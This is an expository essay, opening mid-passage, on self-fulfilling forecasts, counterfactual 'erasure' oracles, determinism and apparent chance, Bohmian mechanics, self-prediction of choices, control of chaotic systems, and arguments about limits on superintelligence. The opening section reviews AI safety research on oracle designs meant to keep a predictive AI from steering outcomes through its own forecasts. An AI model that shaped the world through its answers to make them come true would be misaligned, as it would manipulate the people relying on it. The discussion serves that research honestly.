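where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is the score from a proper scoring rule. The machine can earn something only when nobody reads its answer, so its best strategy is to report the expected outcome given an erasure. That expectation doesn't depend on what the machine writes. The equation F(p) = p, which the forecaster of the previous section had to solve, no longer arises, and neither does the choice between several solutions.

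Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the forecast was erased before anyone read it, the companies' profits were 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If investors read it, the profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero when the forecasts were erased, but not when investors read them. For a company that would have earned 6, it learned to forecast 6, and when investors read this the profit was 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have matched the resulting profit.

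The method needs real erasures for the machine to learn from. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, doctors must try the treatment in the erased cases. They also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second machine the same question, or the first machine will forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) recommends that the imagined world contain no other AI predictors, or only ones that everybody ignores. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the erasures into the machine's planning model, so its users never lose an answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the original design as twin networks, one for the actual world and one for the world where nobody reads the answer, and only the second network affects the machine's reward.

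Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the answer describes the wrong situation, because it assumes that the people who asked the question won't read the answer, when they intend to. The following tent map calculation, derived for illustration and not a published result, shows how serious this can be.

Suppose x starts at √2 − 1, or about 0.414. As before, announcing a forecast p adds εp to x, with ε = 10⁻⁶, but now only if somebody reads the forecast. An oracle knows the starting value and the rule exactly. It forecasts the state at step 25 on the assumption that nobody will read the forecast, and announces 0.812. Somebody reads it, which adds 0.000000812 to x.

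| Step | Unread history | Read history | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.0000008 |
| 10 | 0.155 | 0.156 | 0.0008 |
| 15 | 0.950 | 0.977 | 0.027 |
| 17 | 0.200 | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| 20 | 0.400 | 0.748 | 0.348 |
| 25 | 0.812 | 0.058 | 0.754 |

The forecast correctly describes what would have happened if no one had read it, but it is badly wrong about what actually happens. The difference hardly matters until about step 15. By step 20 the two histories have separated, and from then on the forecast is useless for predicting the actual value of x. About thirty self-consistent forecasts exist for step 25, and any of them would have come true if the oracle had given it. They are ruled out because the oracle is asked what would happen if its forecast went unread.

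Reading the forecast does not change the long-run frequencies, because they are the same for almost every starting value. Suppose the oracle knows x only to within a millionth and honestly reports a 10% chance that x will be between 0.2 and 0.3 at step 40. That is a good forecast for both histories, because the announcement, like Park's butterfly, changes what happens but not the odds.

This also explains why an erasure can work in a chaotic world. The automatic system still has to store the forecast, and storing a different number disturbs the surroundings slightly differently. So the details of the future depend on what the oracle wrote, even if nobody reads it. But the probabilities of different outcomes don't, and if the oracle can't calculate the details, the reward depends only on those probabilities.

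The effects of a single accidental push average out in a chaotic system, but the effects of people acting on a forecast do not. The investors in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment push profits up every time, in proportion to the forecast, so the unread forecast is wrong on average as well as in detail. Heitzig suggests reporting a range in such cases. Imagine a start-up with a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. A forecast of 10% would come true if announced, and repeatedly revising a first draft of 40% would arrive at 10%. In the simplest version of Heitzig's scheme, the oracle announces "between 10% and 40%", and the actual chance stays in that range whichever part of it people believe. A fixed rule, rather than the oracle's choice, determines the range. The range excludes 90%, which would also come true if announced.

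## Why can a deterministic world look random from inside?

An oracle that knows x only to within a millionth must report odds for step 40, even though the rule leaves nothing to chance and x can take only one value there. Predictability, unlike determinism, depends on who is forecasting the system and what they can measure, as well as on the system's laws.

A system can be predictable in aggregate without being deterministic. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, no law determines when a particular radium atom will decay, but a physicist can reliably predict that about half the atoms in a gram will decay within 1,600 years.

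Indeterminism does not always look like chance either. Werndl's *Determinism and Indeterminism* describes an example from the philosopher John Norton, in which a ball rests on the highest point of a dome. For a dome of the right shape, Newton's equations allow the ball to sit there for ever or to start rolling at any moment, with no probabilities for when. Philosophers dispute whether such a perfectly rigid dome belongs in Newtonian physics. If it does, even a forecaster with complete knowledge of the present could not predict when the ball will move. In the tent map, an observer with a crude instrument sees what looks like pure chance, with exact probabilities, although complete knowledge of the present would be enough to predict every later state.

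### Coin tosses from the tent map

Suppose an observer of the tent map writes L when x is in the left half of the interval and R when it is in the right half, and records nothing else. From a start of √2 − 1, or about 0.414, the first twenty records are

LRLRR RRRLL LLRRL RLLLR

with ten of each letter. To see why the record resembles a series of coin tosses, let the starting value be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The first letter is then L or R with equal probability. If it is L, x is equally likely to be anywhere in the left half, and doubling spreads these possibilities evenly over the whole interval. If it is R, the same thing happens with the order reversed. Either way, the first letter gives no information about where x is now, so the second letter is again L or R with equal probability. The argument repeats at every step. Every string of n letters therefore has probability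 1/2ⁿ, exactly as for n tosses of a fair coin. Nolland (2025), in *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts*, uses a close relative of the tent map to make the same point.

A long record contains information only about the past. A record of twenty letters determines the starting value to within a millionth, but the current x could still be anywhere.

A few starting values are exceptions. From 0.300, for example, the record soon settles into alternating L and R forever. Together, these exceptions have a probability of zero.

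In 1919 the mathematician Richard von Mises proposed a definition of randomness based on the failure of gambling systems. Vitányi explains in *Randomness* that, under this definition, a sequence is random if the frequency of each outcome approaches a limit and no rule for choosing when to bet, based on earlier outcomes, can pick out tosses with a different frequency. For almost every starting value, the L and R record passes this test against any rule that a computer could follow. But the result depends on what the gambler can see, because a gambler who can see x to three decimal places will win nearly all of the next few bets.

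Looking patternless is an even weaker sign of randomness. Vitányi notes that the digits of π pass statistical tests, although a short program can print them. Similarly, anyone who knew that x started at √2 − 1 could calculate all twenty letters above.

### Can observations tell chance from chaos?

A finer instrument lets the observer predict more letters, but the next one after those is still a coin toss. If the observer divides the interval into 1,024 equal cells and records which cell x is in, they can work out the letter for the present step and the next nine, but not the one after that. The sequence of cells is also random to the observer, because one step of the map stretches a cell to cover exactly two cells, and x is equally likely to be in either. This sequence is a Markov process, meaning that the odds for the next outcome depend only on the current one. Using a million cells or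 more gives another Markov process, in which each cell still leads to one of two others.

Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, showed how generally deterministic systems can look random to an observer. Werndl calls a deterministic system and a random process observationally equivalent if they have the same possible observations and give every sequence of observations the same probability. An instrument gives the same reading for many different states, so the same reading can be followed by different readings.

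Werndl's *Evidence for the Deterministic or the Indeterministic Description?* gives a condition under which some future observations must have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The system must never carry a region of states exactly onto itself, after any number of steps, unless that region has a probability of 0 or 1. Then, for any instrument with a finite number of readings and any number of steps ahead, there is at least one present reading after which every reading is possible and none is certain. Two hard balls bouncing around a box under Newton's laws meet this condition.

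Conversely, for every random process there is a deterministic system that produces the same observations. One can build it by letting each state encode the process's entire past and future, which Werndl regards as a cheat. But many Markov processes also have a deterministic equivalent that obeys Newton's laws.

The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov hoped to distinguish deterministic models from random ones by how much new information they produce at each step. He expected the deterministic models used in science to produce none, but a few years later mathematicians found that many Newtonian systems do produce new information. The tent map, which is also deterministic, produces an L or R at each step that can't be predicted from the earlier record of Ls and Rs.

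For some deterministic systems, however small a distance one chooses, there is a Markov process whose outcomes always stay within that distance of the system's states. The philosopher Patrick Suppes concluded in the 1990s that observations can support deterministic and random models equally well.

John Winnie disagreed, arguing that if each improvement in the instrument reveals a new random process on a smaller scale, we have good inductive reason to think the underlying system is deterministic. Werndl accepts this only for observers whose accuracy has no limit. Suppose x really moved between a billion tiny cells purely by chance. An observer who could measure only to within a millionth would find a finer random process with every improvement and, by Winnie's argument, would wrongly conclude that the world was deterministic.

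Evidence from other systems can still favour one model. Pigeon breeders' results support Darwin's account of natural selection because his general theory covers both artificial and natural selection. Similarly, the success of Newtonian mechanics with other moving bodies supports the Newtonian model of two balls in a box. The random process obtained by blurring this model has no such support of its own, so Werndl prefers the deterministic model.

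This reasoning matters most to an embedded observer, whose accuracy may be limited in principle, like that of the observers made of particles for whom Gonda and colleagues derived a limit. But Newtonian mechanics is an approximation, so its successes are evidence for determinism on the scales where it works, not at the deepest level. Nolland goes further and suggests that the distinction between determinism and chance may belong only to our models. On this view, we should commit to what the rival models share, namely the possible observed histories and their probabilities. That is sensible advice about what observations can establish, but there may still be a fact about whether the world is deterministic, and Nolland leaves that possibility open.

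### Are the odds only ignorance?

The coin-toss argument assumed that the starting value was equally likely to lie anywhere. The method of arbitrary functions, which Henri Poincaré developed from an idea of Johannes von Kries, shows that this assumption hardly matters. If the odds of 1/2 depended on it, they might only describe someone's ignorance of the starting value.

Suppose one forecaster expects x to start high and gives it a probability of b³ of lying below any value b. Another holds the mirror-image opinion and expects x to start low. For the first letter, one gives R a probability of 87.5% and the other 12.5%. After one step of the tent map, both give R a probability of 40.6%, because the fold lays the two halves of the interval on top of each other. The probability is 47.7% after two steps, 49.4% after three, and 49.9% after four. Someone who is sure that x started between 0.300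 and 0.301 reaches a probability close to 1/2 after about ten steps.

Poincaré's example was a roulette wheel with many narrow red and black sectors. A slightly faster spin can change the result from red to black, so any small range of speeds contains about as many that lead to red as to black. The chances of red and black are therefore about equal whether the croupier tends to spin hard or gently, as long as the probability of each speed changes little over such a small range.

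The method also works without chaos. Poincaré applied it to the asteroids, treating each one's position around the sky as a starting angle plus a constant speed multiplied by time. *On error operators related to the arbitrary functions principle* (2013) states that if the starting angle and speed have a joint probability density, the distribution of the angle approaches an even spread around the circle as time passes. The uncertainty in the angle grows only in proportion to time, but it eventually covers the whole circle. After Poincaré, Eberhard Hopf connected such results with mixing.

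Some starting distributions break the rule. A precise machine could spin the wheel only at speeds that lead to red. The wheel would then stop on red every time, even though only half of all starting states lead to red. Werndl uses this case to argue against the idea that an outcome's probability is simply the proportion of starting states that lead to it.

So the method needs some assumption about how systems start, and *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) identifies two problems with it. Someone has to justify the starting distribution, and has to do so without using probabilities, or the method explains probabilities by other probabilities. Philosophers have proposed several answers:

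- Wayne Myrvold treats the starting distributions as the beliefs of reasonable people. The resulting odds then combine opinion with physics, and the physics does most of the work.
- Michael Strevens relies on the actual starting states in long series of trials, which nearly always vary smoothly enough. Werndl objects that a bare list of past spins can't predict the next ones, whereas a croupier's habits can.
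- Werndl takes the distribution to be a physical fact about how someone or something sets the system going.

Werndl's answer fits a croupier or a coin tosser well, but it is harder to apply to the universe as a whole, which started only once.

A well-known argument holds that chances between 0 and 1 can't exist in a deterministic world. David Lewis held that if you know the chance of an event is 1/2, you should be 50% confident of it, unless you have information that overrides the chance, such as news from the future. He also held that the laws and the past never count as overriding information. But in a deterministic world they imply the outcome, so you should be certain of it, and the chance can't be 1/2. Werndl, following Roman Frigg and Carl Hoefer, replies that an exact description of the starting state should also count as overriding information. This is reasonable for an embedded observer,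 which can't get such a description. The odds then reflect more than ignorance, since people who disagree about the starting state will agree on the odds, and a gambler who ignores them will lose money. Park's claim that a butterfly leaves a tornado's probability unchanged also relies on the odds staying the same under different assumptions about the starting state.

### Noise from the observer's own body

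An outsider who recorded only L and R would also see these coin tosses, but could always switch to a perfect instrument. In the 1980s the chaos theorist Otto Rössler proposed that an insider has no such option. He suggested that an observer inside a chaotic world sees noise that it can never remove, although an outsider would find none. He thought quantum uncertainty might be noise of this kind. He called the study of a world from within "endophysics".

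A simple model, constructed here for illustration, shows how apparent randomness could arise in a deterministic world. Suppose a dial shows x + r, where x is a property of the object and r comes from the chaotic jostling of molecules in the observer's own body and instruments. An outsider who knows r can subtract it from the reading to get x. The insider would have to measure r first, using other molecules that add more jostling. The insider's readings therefore scatter as if by chance, even though everything in the model is deterministic.

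*Building the Observer into the System* (Fields, 2016) places endophysics in a longer tradition that rejects the detached observer even in classical physics. Fields treats the world as a black box, and an observer only ever has a finite list of its finite inputs and outputs. If one box contained a tent map and another a fair coin, no such list could show for certain which was which. Fields argues that observers limited in this way need the mathematics of quantum theory to describe even a classical world.

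The mechanism in Rössler's proposal is sound, but being inside isn't enough to make the noise irreducible. In the particle world of Gonda and colleagues, an observer who knows the complete starting state of its pointers can learn everything about another object. The noise is therefore irreducible only if the insider also starts with some ignorance about its own parts. Real observers start with plenty, but this doesn't follow from their being inside. The proposal also hasn't produced a derivation of quantum theory from chaotic molecules that physicists accept.

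Sassoli de Bianchi (2018), in *God may not play dice, but human observers surely do*, argues that some randomness can't be removed even in principle. In his example, you pull hard on both ends of an elastic band until it snaps, and the band counts as "left-handed" if the longest piece stays in your left hand. Each break may be deterministic, but you can't control your pull well enough to know the result beforehand. If you could, Sassoli de Bianchi says, you would no longer be observing the same property, because uncontrolled pulling is part of its definition. He concludes that the indeterminism is genuine, which seems too strong. The example shows that we can define a test whose result the person performing it can't foresee, but an onlooker who knew everything about the band and the muscles still could.

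### What insiders can know in Bohmian mechanics

A more exact example is the deterministic version of quantum mechanics that David Bohm published in 1952. In this theory, particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides their motion. The wave and the positions at one time fix everything that happens later. Yet the theory makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, including its probabilities.

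A deterministic world can look random from inside because of a condition called quantum equilibrium, in which the particles' positions are distributed according to the square of the wave's size. A particle is therefore most likely to be where the wave is strongest. Bonds, Burson and colleagues (2024) note in *Quantum Probability via the Method of Arbitrary Functions* that if a system is in equilibrium at one time, the laws keep it there.

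Whatever an observer knows about a particle must be stored somewhere, in ink or a computer or a brain, and so in the positions of other particles. In 1992 Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì proved that, in equilibrium, even someone who knew all those other positions could not locate the particle more precisely than the square of its wave allows. They called this limit absolute uncertainty.

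An observer can narrow a particle's wave by measuring its position, but a narrow wave spreads quickly. If a measurement confines a free electron to about the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, its wave spreads at nearly 600 kilometres per second. A millionth of a second later, the electron's position is uncertain by more than half a metre. In Bohm's theory, its final position depends on where it started within that atom's width, which the observer could not have known. The spreading wave magnifies this hidden difference in starting position nearly six billion times without any chaos.

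Bohm's theory is the best example of a deterministic theory in which insiders face chance that no instrument can remove. An outsider who could see the positions would need no probabilities. But here too, the limit comes from the equilibrium condition as well as from being inside. Dürr and colleagues argue that the great majority of possible starting arrangements lead to equilibrium. Antony Valentini instead regards equilibrium as a state that matter settled into, as a gas settles to an even temperature, and has argued that observers with access to matter out of equilibrium could overcome the limit. No experiment has found such matter. Experiments also haven't shown that Bohm's theory is true, since versions of quantum mechanics with real chance fit the same results. The theory shows that a deterministic world can look random to insiders, but it isn't evidence that our own world is deterministic.

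### Can you forecast your own choice?

People are also uncertain about their own future choices, and this seems different from uncertainty about a coin toss. Donald MacKay, who called such choices "logically indeterminate", argued that the two differ even if brains are entirely mechanical.

Suppose a scientist knows every detail of your brain at 11:00, correctly calculates that you will order tea at noon, and doesn't tell you. MacKay asked whether you would have been right to believe the forecast. Your beliefs are part of your brain's state, so believing it would have put your brain in a different state from the one the scientist used, and the calculation would no longer have applied to you.

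The scientist could try to allow for this by finding a self-consistent forecast, one that would come true if you believed it. There may well be one, but it describes your brain on the assumption that you believe it. If you reject it, that assumption is false, so you haven't made a mistake about yourself. MacKay concluded that you can reject any forecast of what you will choose without being wrong, although an onlooker would be wrong to doubt the one hidden from you.

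The argument works for choices that depend on what you believe about them, but many choices don't. If you would order tea whether or not you believed the forecast, you would be wrong to reject it. Where the argument does work, it limits what you could be bound to believe but doesn't affect the scientist's calculation.

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defended a broader thesis, that deliberation crowds out prediction. They held that while you are deciding between tea and coffee, you can't sensibly assign a probability to choosing either. One of their arguments is about betting. Philosophers often measure how probable you think something is by the price you would pay for a ticket worth $1 if it happens. Suppose you prefer tea to coffee by 10 cents' worth. You should then pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if you order coffee, because you can order coffee and come out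 ahead. You should also pay up to $1 for a ticket on tea. These prices add up to $1.90, but the probabilities of two exclusive options can't add up to more than 1. The prices reflect what you could gain by choosing your order to win the bet, rather than how likely you think each order is.

They also argued that such probabilities would be useless. To choose between tea and coffee, you compare how good each would be, and knowing how likely you are to pick each one doesn't help.

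In 2002 Wlodek Rabinowicz and James Joyce each defended self-prediction against these arguments. The betting argument does show that bets are a bad way to measure what people expect of themselves, because betting can change those expectations. It doesn't show that people have no such expectations. Forecasts of one's own choice can also be useful. Someone still deciding whether to accept a job in another city may be 80% sure that they will take it, and sensibly start looking at rents. The thesis is right in the narrower sense that a forecast can't replace the decision, because a person who waited to see what they would choose might never choose.

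### Why the future feels open

Ismael treats decisions as self-fulfilling predictions and, in *The Open Universe*, builds a wider account of time on them. The account starts from an ordinary difference in knowledge. Tracks in the snow show which path a skier took, but nothing shows as clearly which path the next skier will take. Physicists explain this difference by adding two assumptions to the classical laws, a standard way of assigning probabilities to microscopic states and a highly ordered beginning of the universe. Together, these assumptions imply that the present is full of traces of the past but has nothing comparable for the future.

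The physicist Roger Penrose objected in 1979 that this leaves out the main thing, which is that the future seems to be something we can affect, not just something harder to know than the past. Someone looking across a valley doesn't know what lies behind the next hill, but doesn't feel that the land there is still undecided.

Ismael argues that a deterministic world can look random from inside because a person's forecasts of their own future can change that future. If you settle on the cautious option in a big decision and your partner remarks that this was predictable, you may be annoyed enough to switch. Any forecast that reaches you before you act can become a reason to do something else, so you can't treat your next action as a fixed fact to be discovered. Ismael's argument about light cones shows that insiders also lack information, but that is a separate problem, because more facts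 about the world would not stop you from reacting to the forecast.

The future should then seem more open the more your decisions affect it. They strongly affect where your hand will be in a second, but not whether the sun will rise. This fits experience well. It explains less about habitual choices, which people can often forecast correctly and still feel free to change. Perhaps they feel free because they could react to the forecast, even if they never do.

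In *The practical arrow*, Price argues that Ismael's explanation of why we can't affect the past is incomplete, because it must appeal to the direction we face in time as agents as well as to the physics. The objection has some force, since Ismael's account begins with creatures that already gather information first and act afterwards. But it concerns the difference between past and future, and doesn't reopen the question of determinism.

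Ismael's account can't be evidence against determinism, because it assumes deterministic laws. The other arguments about choice can't be either, because they also apply to a deterministic chess program. Suppose the program's code fixes every step, and it is comparing two moves. Anyone with a copy of the program and a faster computer can find out which move it will make. If the program uses forecasts as input to its calculation, a forecast that was correct while hidden may fail once the program receives it, as MacKay said. Offering the program extra points for one of the moves may change its choice, so its bets would not measure its expectations. And until the calculation ends, the program has to treat both moves as available, or it would have nothing to compare.

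## Can an agent steer a system that it cannot forecast?

An agent can steer a chaotic system far beyond its prediction horizon if it keeps measuring and correcting the system. Balancing a broom on your palm is similar. You couldn't say which way the broom would fall if you held your hand still, but you can keep it upright for minutes by moving your hand, and to do that you only need to see which way it is leaning now.

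A chaotic system amplifies small pushes as well as small errors. In the tent map, moving x by a thousandth of the interval's width can change its value nine steps later by about half that width. *The control of chaos*, a review by Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), points out that a large change in the behaviour of a system without chaos generally takes a similarly large push.

To steer a chaotic system, a controller (the person or machine doing the steering) has to choose the right pushes. It chooses each one using its latest measurement, so it can change the odds of different outcomes. The flap of a butterfly's wings is not chosen this way, so it changes the later weather without changing the odds of any particular kind of weather.

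### The Ott–Grebogi–Yorke method

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, set out a method that needs only small adjustments. It relies on the fact that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits. These are paths that would repeat for ever if the system were exactly on them, but the slightest disturbance makes it leave. In the tent map, one such orbit alternates between 0.4 and 0.8, and another stays at 2/3. A chaotic system sooner or later passes close to each of its orbits, and the controller can then keep it there. The method has six steps:

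1. Measure one quantity repeatedly, and combine each reading with a few earlier ones to stand in for the full state. The controller doesn't need to know the system's equations.
2. Note the state each time the trajectory crosses a chosen surface. A periodic orbit then shows up as one point, or a few points, to which the system keeps returning.
3. Choose the orbit that gives the best performance.
4. Estimate from the data how fast small deviations from that orbit grow, and how far the orbit moves when someone slightly changes a setting of the system.
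5. Leave the system alone until it comes close to the orbit.
6. Change the setting just enough to cancel the growing part of the deviation. Repeat this at every return.

For an orbit that appears as a single point, let d be the system's distance from the point in the direction in which deviations grow. Let a be the factor by which d grows between returns, and g the distance the point moves per unit of adjustment. The required adjustment is

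p = a d / ((a − 1) g)

In the tent map, let p be a correction that the controller adds to each new value of x. The point 2/3 is fixed because the rule sends it to 2 − 4/3 = 2/3. The slope there is a = −2, and adding p moves the fixed point by p/3, so g = 1/3. The formula then gives p = 2d, which is correct because the rule turns a deviation of d into −2d, and adding 2d brings it to zero.

Suppose the controller can add or subtract at most 0.001, and x arrives at 0.6674. Cancelling the deviation at once would take a correction of about 0.0015, so the original method would do nothing. But a controller that pushes as hard as it can will succeed in two steps:

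| Step | x without control | Correction | x with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6674 | none | 0.6674 |
| 1 | 0.6652 | +0.0010 | 0.6662 |
| 2 | 0.6696 | −0.0009 | 0.6667 |
| 3 | 0.6608 | none | 0.6667 |
| 8 | 0.8544 | none | 0.6667 |

This works whenever x is within a thousandth of 2/3, which happens on one step in 500. Boccaletti and colleagues estimate the average wait as one divided by that frequency, which gives 500 steps, but that is too short here. A value that close to 2/3 often stays close on the next step, so visits come in runs of two steps on average. From outside this range, x can enter it only through a strip 0.001 wide around 1/3, so a new run begins about once every 1,000 steps. The controller therefore waits about 1,000 steps on average, although about one wait in twenty lasts more than 3,000. With corrections ten times smaller, it would wait ten times as long.

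The controller can shorten the wait by using a short forecast. Pushes from −0.001 to +0.001 lead to values spread over almost the whole interval about ten steps later, so one of them will bring x close to 2/3. To find that push, the controller must know x to within about a millionth. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reported the first experiment to steer a chaotic system quickly to a chosen state in this way.

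Boccaletti and colleagues list many chaotic systems that researchers have controlled in the laboratory, including a metal ribbon in a magnetic field, lasers, chemical reactions and a rabbit's heart. In all of these, small corrections can only hold the system on a path it could nearly follow by itself. The tent map sends 0.7 to 0.6, so keeping x at 0.7 would take a correction of 0.1 at every step.

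### How much measurement does it take?

An instrument accurate to a millionth lets a passive forecaster predict x only about 17 steps ahead. A controller with the same instrument can keep x within two millionths of 2/3 indefinitely, because it measures again before the error in the last measurement has grown. It can then correctly forecast that x will be about 0.667 a million steps later, though this forecast, like a self-fulfilling one, depends on the controller's own actions.

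The data-rate theorem states how much information a controller needs. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the usual version, for a linear system without noise. If deviations grow by factors a₁, a₂ and so on in the system's unstable directions, the controller must receive more than

log₂|a₁| + log₂|a₂| + …

bits per step. The same formula applies to holding a nonlinear system at an equilibrium, with the growth factors measured close to that point. At 2/3 in the tent map there is one factor, of size 2, and log₂ 2 = 1. Holding x there therefore takes more than one bit of measurement per step.

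Suppose the controller knows that x lies somewhere in a stretch of width w. The next step doubles the width to 2w, and the answer to one yes-or-no question halves it back to w. Even tiny outside disturbances then widen the stretch, so the uncertainty slowly accumulates. With three possible messages instead of two, the controller can narrow the stretch to two-thirds of w at each step. If disturbances add b to the width each time, it settles at 3b.

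Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that three messages are the minimum for a growth factor of 2 when every measurement must use the same fixed set of messages. For a growth factor a, the minimum is a rounded down to a whole number, plus one. If the number of messages can vary, an average only slightly above one bit is enough for a growth factor of 2. For example, the controller could receive one bit per step and a second bit every tenth step.

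Predicting the tent map 1,000 steps ahead requires knowing the starting value to about 300 decimal places, or about 1,000 bits. A controller that receives one of three possible messages at each step gets about 1,600 bits over the same 1,000 steps. That is more information in total, but it arrives gradually, after the system has magnified each difference enough for an ordinary instrument to detect it.

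### Delay, disturbance and opposition

Delay is a problem because errors grow between the measurement and the correction. In the tent map, with an instrument accurate to a millionth and corrections of up to a thousandth, the controller can hold x near 2/3 despite a delay of eight steps, but not reliably with a delay of ten. It needs a forecast covering only the delay and the next step. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) adapts the Ott–Grebogi–Yorke method to systems that change faster than the equipment can respond, by calculating each correction one or more cycles ahead.

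Unmodelled disturbances can interrupt control if they are too large. In the tent map, corrections of up to a thousandth can always keep x in the window if disturbances are no larger than half a thousandth. A larger disturbance can knock x out, and the controller must then wait for x to return. Ott and colleagues saw this in simulations with random noise, where long quiet periods alternated with bursts of chaos. They consider the method effective as long as the quiet periods are much longer than the waits.

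The controller's own heat and vibration also disturb the system. Unlike a long-range forecaster, the controller often doesn't need a model of itself, because it measures the system again after each push and can correct for its own effects if they are small enough.

A rival agent is harder to counter than noise because it can choose the most damaging disturbance. If a rival can see x and push slightly more than half as hard as the controller, it can always drive x away from 2/3. Instability helps the rival because the system amplifies any deviation that the controller fails to cancel.

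### Steering simulated weather

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested whether a controller with imperfect data could keep the solution to Lorenz's three fluid equations circling one of its two centres without switching to the other. One simulation stood in for nature. The controller received only noisy observations of it, every eight steps, and used them to make three forecasts from slightly different starting states.

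If any forecast switched centres, the controller gave nature a small push at each of the next seven steps. The direction of the push came from the difference between a forecast that switched and one that didn't. Miyoshi and Sun ran each version of the experiment 40 times, with each run lasting 8,000 steps, or about 106 circuits. They counted a run as a success only if nature never switched.

With forecasts four circuits long, and all three variables observed and pushed, the success rates were:

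| Size of each push | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 97.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% |

A push of 0.05 was about a sixth of the typical error in the controller's estimate of the state. Pushes in random directions did not work. The largest pushes did worse partly because the controller sometimes responded to false alarms and disturbed simulations that would have stayed on course.

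In Lorenz's equations, the controller rarely succeeded with forecasts shorter than about two and a half circuits. It had to detect a coming switch early enough for small pushes to grow and prevent it. Weaker pushes need more time to grow, so they require longer forecasts. Holding the tent map at 2/3 takes only a one-step forecast, because the controller waits until a small correction is enough.

More accurate observations did not always help. When the controller observed only one variable, x, it succeeded in all 40 runs at push sizes from 0.03 to 0.1, probably because its forecasts then spread out more and gave earlier warning of a switch. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) repeated the experiment and found that Miyoshi and Sun's method worked only when the spread was artificially widened, while a different controller worked without this change.

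*Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) used small pushes to avoid extreme events in a larger but still highly simplified system. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) used a realistic weather model instead. Its controller used 100 simulations of a tropical cyclone, updated them with new observations every hour, and forecast one hour ahead. It then removed water vapour from the lowest layer of air at selected places within 500 km of the eye.

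Over three days the storm weakened in five of the six versions of the experiment, all except the one in which the controller could act in the fewest places. The area treated at any one time could be under 1,000 square kilometres, compared with roughly 100,000 in an earlier study of cooling the sea surface. But the controller had to remove an amount of vapour equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25 to 50%. Sawada and colleagues did not estimate how often the method would succeed, and say they have not shown it to be practical.

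Their storm was also easier to steer than a real one, because it formed in uniform surroundings with no other weather systems nearby. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, examines what happens when a controller can act in only one region. Making the whole atmosphere follow a chosen path would require changes almost everywhere, which is impossible. If the controller acts only locally, errors flow in from the uncontrolled surroundings. Sawada estimates how long the control can last:

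T ≈ (1/λ) ln[(γ + λ) E_in / (b E_out)]

Here λ is the rate at which errors grow outside the region, γ is the rate at which the controller shrinks them inside it, and b measures how strongly the outside affects the inside. E_in and E_out are the initial differences between the actual and desired weather inside and outside the region. The formula has the same form as the one for the prediction horizon, so the time that control lasts grows only logarithmically with the strength of the equipment.

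Sawada tested this on a chaotic equation for a surface, using 100 pairs of actual and desired histories. When controllers covered the whole surface densely enough and acted strongly enough, the actual history converged on the desired one. When they covered only a small square, about 0.4% of the area, the error soon grew again. Control lasted longer when the desired history differed from the natural one mainly inside the square. Sawada fixed the desired history in advance, so a controller that chose a new target as the surroundings changed might do better.

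Finding the right intervention is also difficult. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) proposes redirecting dangerous weather with small, well-timed pushes, but describes calculating the best ones in a full model of the atmosphere as impractical. In *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025), strong interventions sometimes made the simulated weather physically inconsistent, and the simulation failed.

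*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) speeds up the search by using machine-learned weather models. Many of these models underestimate how fast small errors grow, so they may also misjudge the effects of small pushes. A Japanese research programme aims to find ways to make heavy rain less intense by 2050, but the simulations so far do not show that anyone can steer real weather.

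### Does chaos put a ceiling on intelligence?

In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, published a series of articles arguing that chaos limits what even an arbitrarily intelligent machine could do. Heninger and Johnson (2023) set out the general argument in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. Skilful action often depends on predicting its results, but in a chaotic system some of those predictions are impossible beyond a certain time, however intelligent the predictor, so greater intelligence brings diminishing returns.

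Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, illustrates this with a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps between them, L, are 5 cm wide. If the ball's path is off by a small distance s, it strikes the disk at a point where the surface faces a direction different by an angle of about s/R. The bounce doubles that angle, so by the next disk the path is off by at least

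2Ls/R = 5s

Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. Heninger concludes that nobody can launch a ball so that it bounces between the disks more than 12 times, and that this sets a low limit on how well any intelligence can play pinball.

The calculation shows that a single launch can't control the ball for much longer than that, but players don't rely on a single launch. Heninger acknowledges that professionals catch the ball on the flippers, the levers at the bottom of the table, and aim it at ramps that score points and return it safely. They keep it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. Critics replied that this undermines the conclusion, since good players can get very high scores without predicting twelve bounces.

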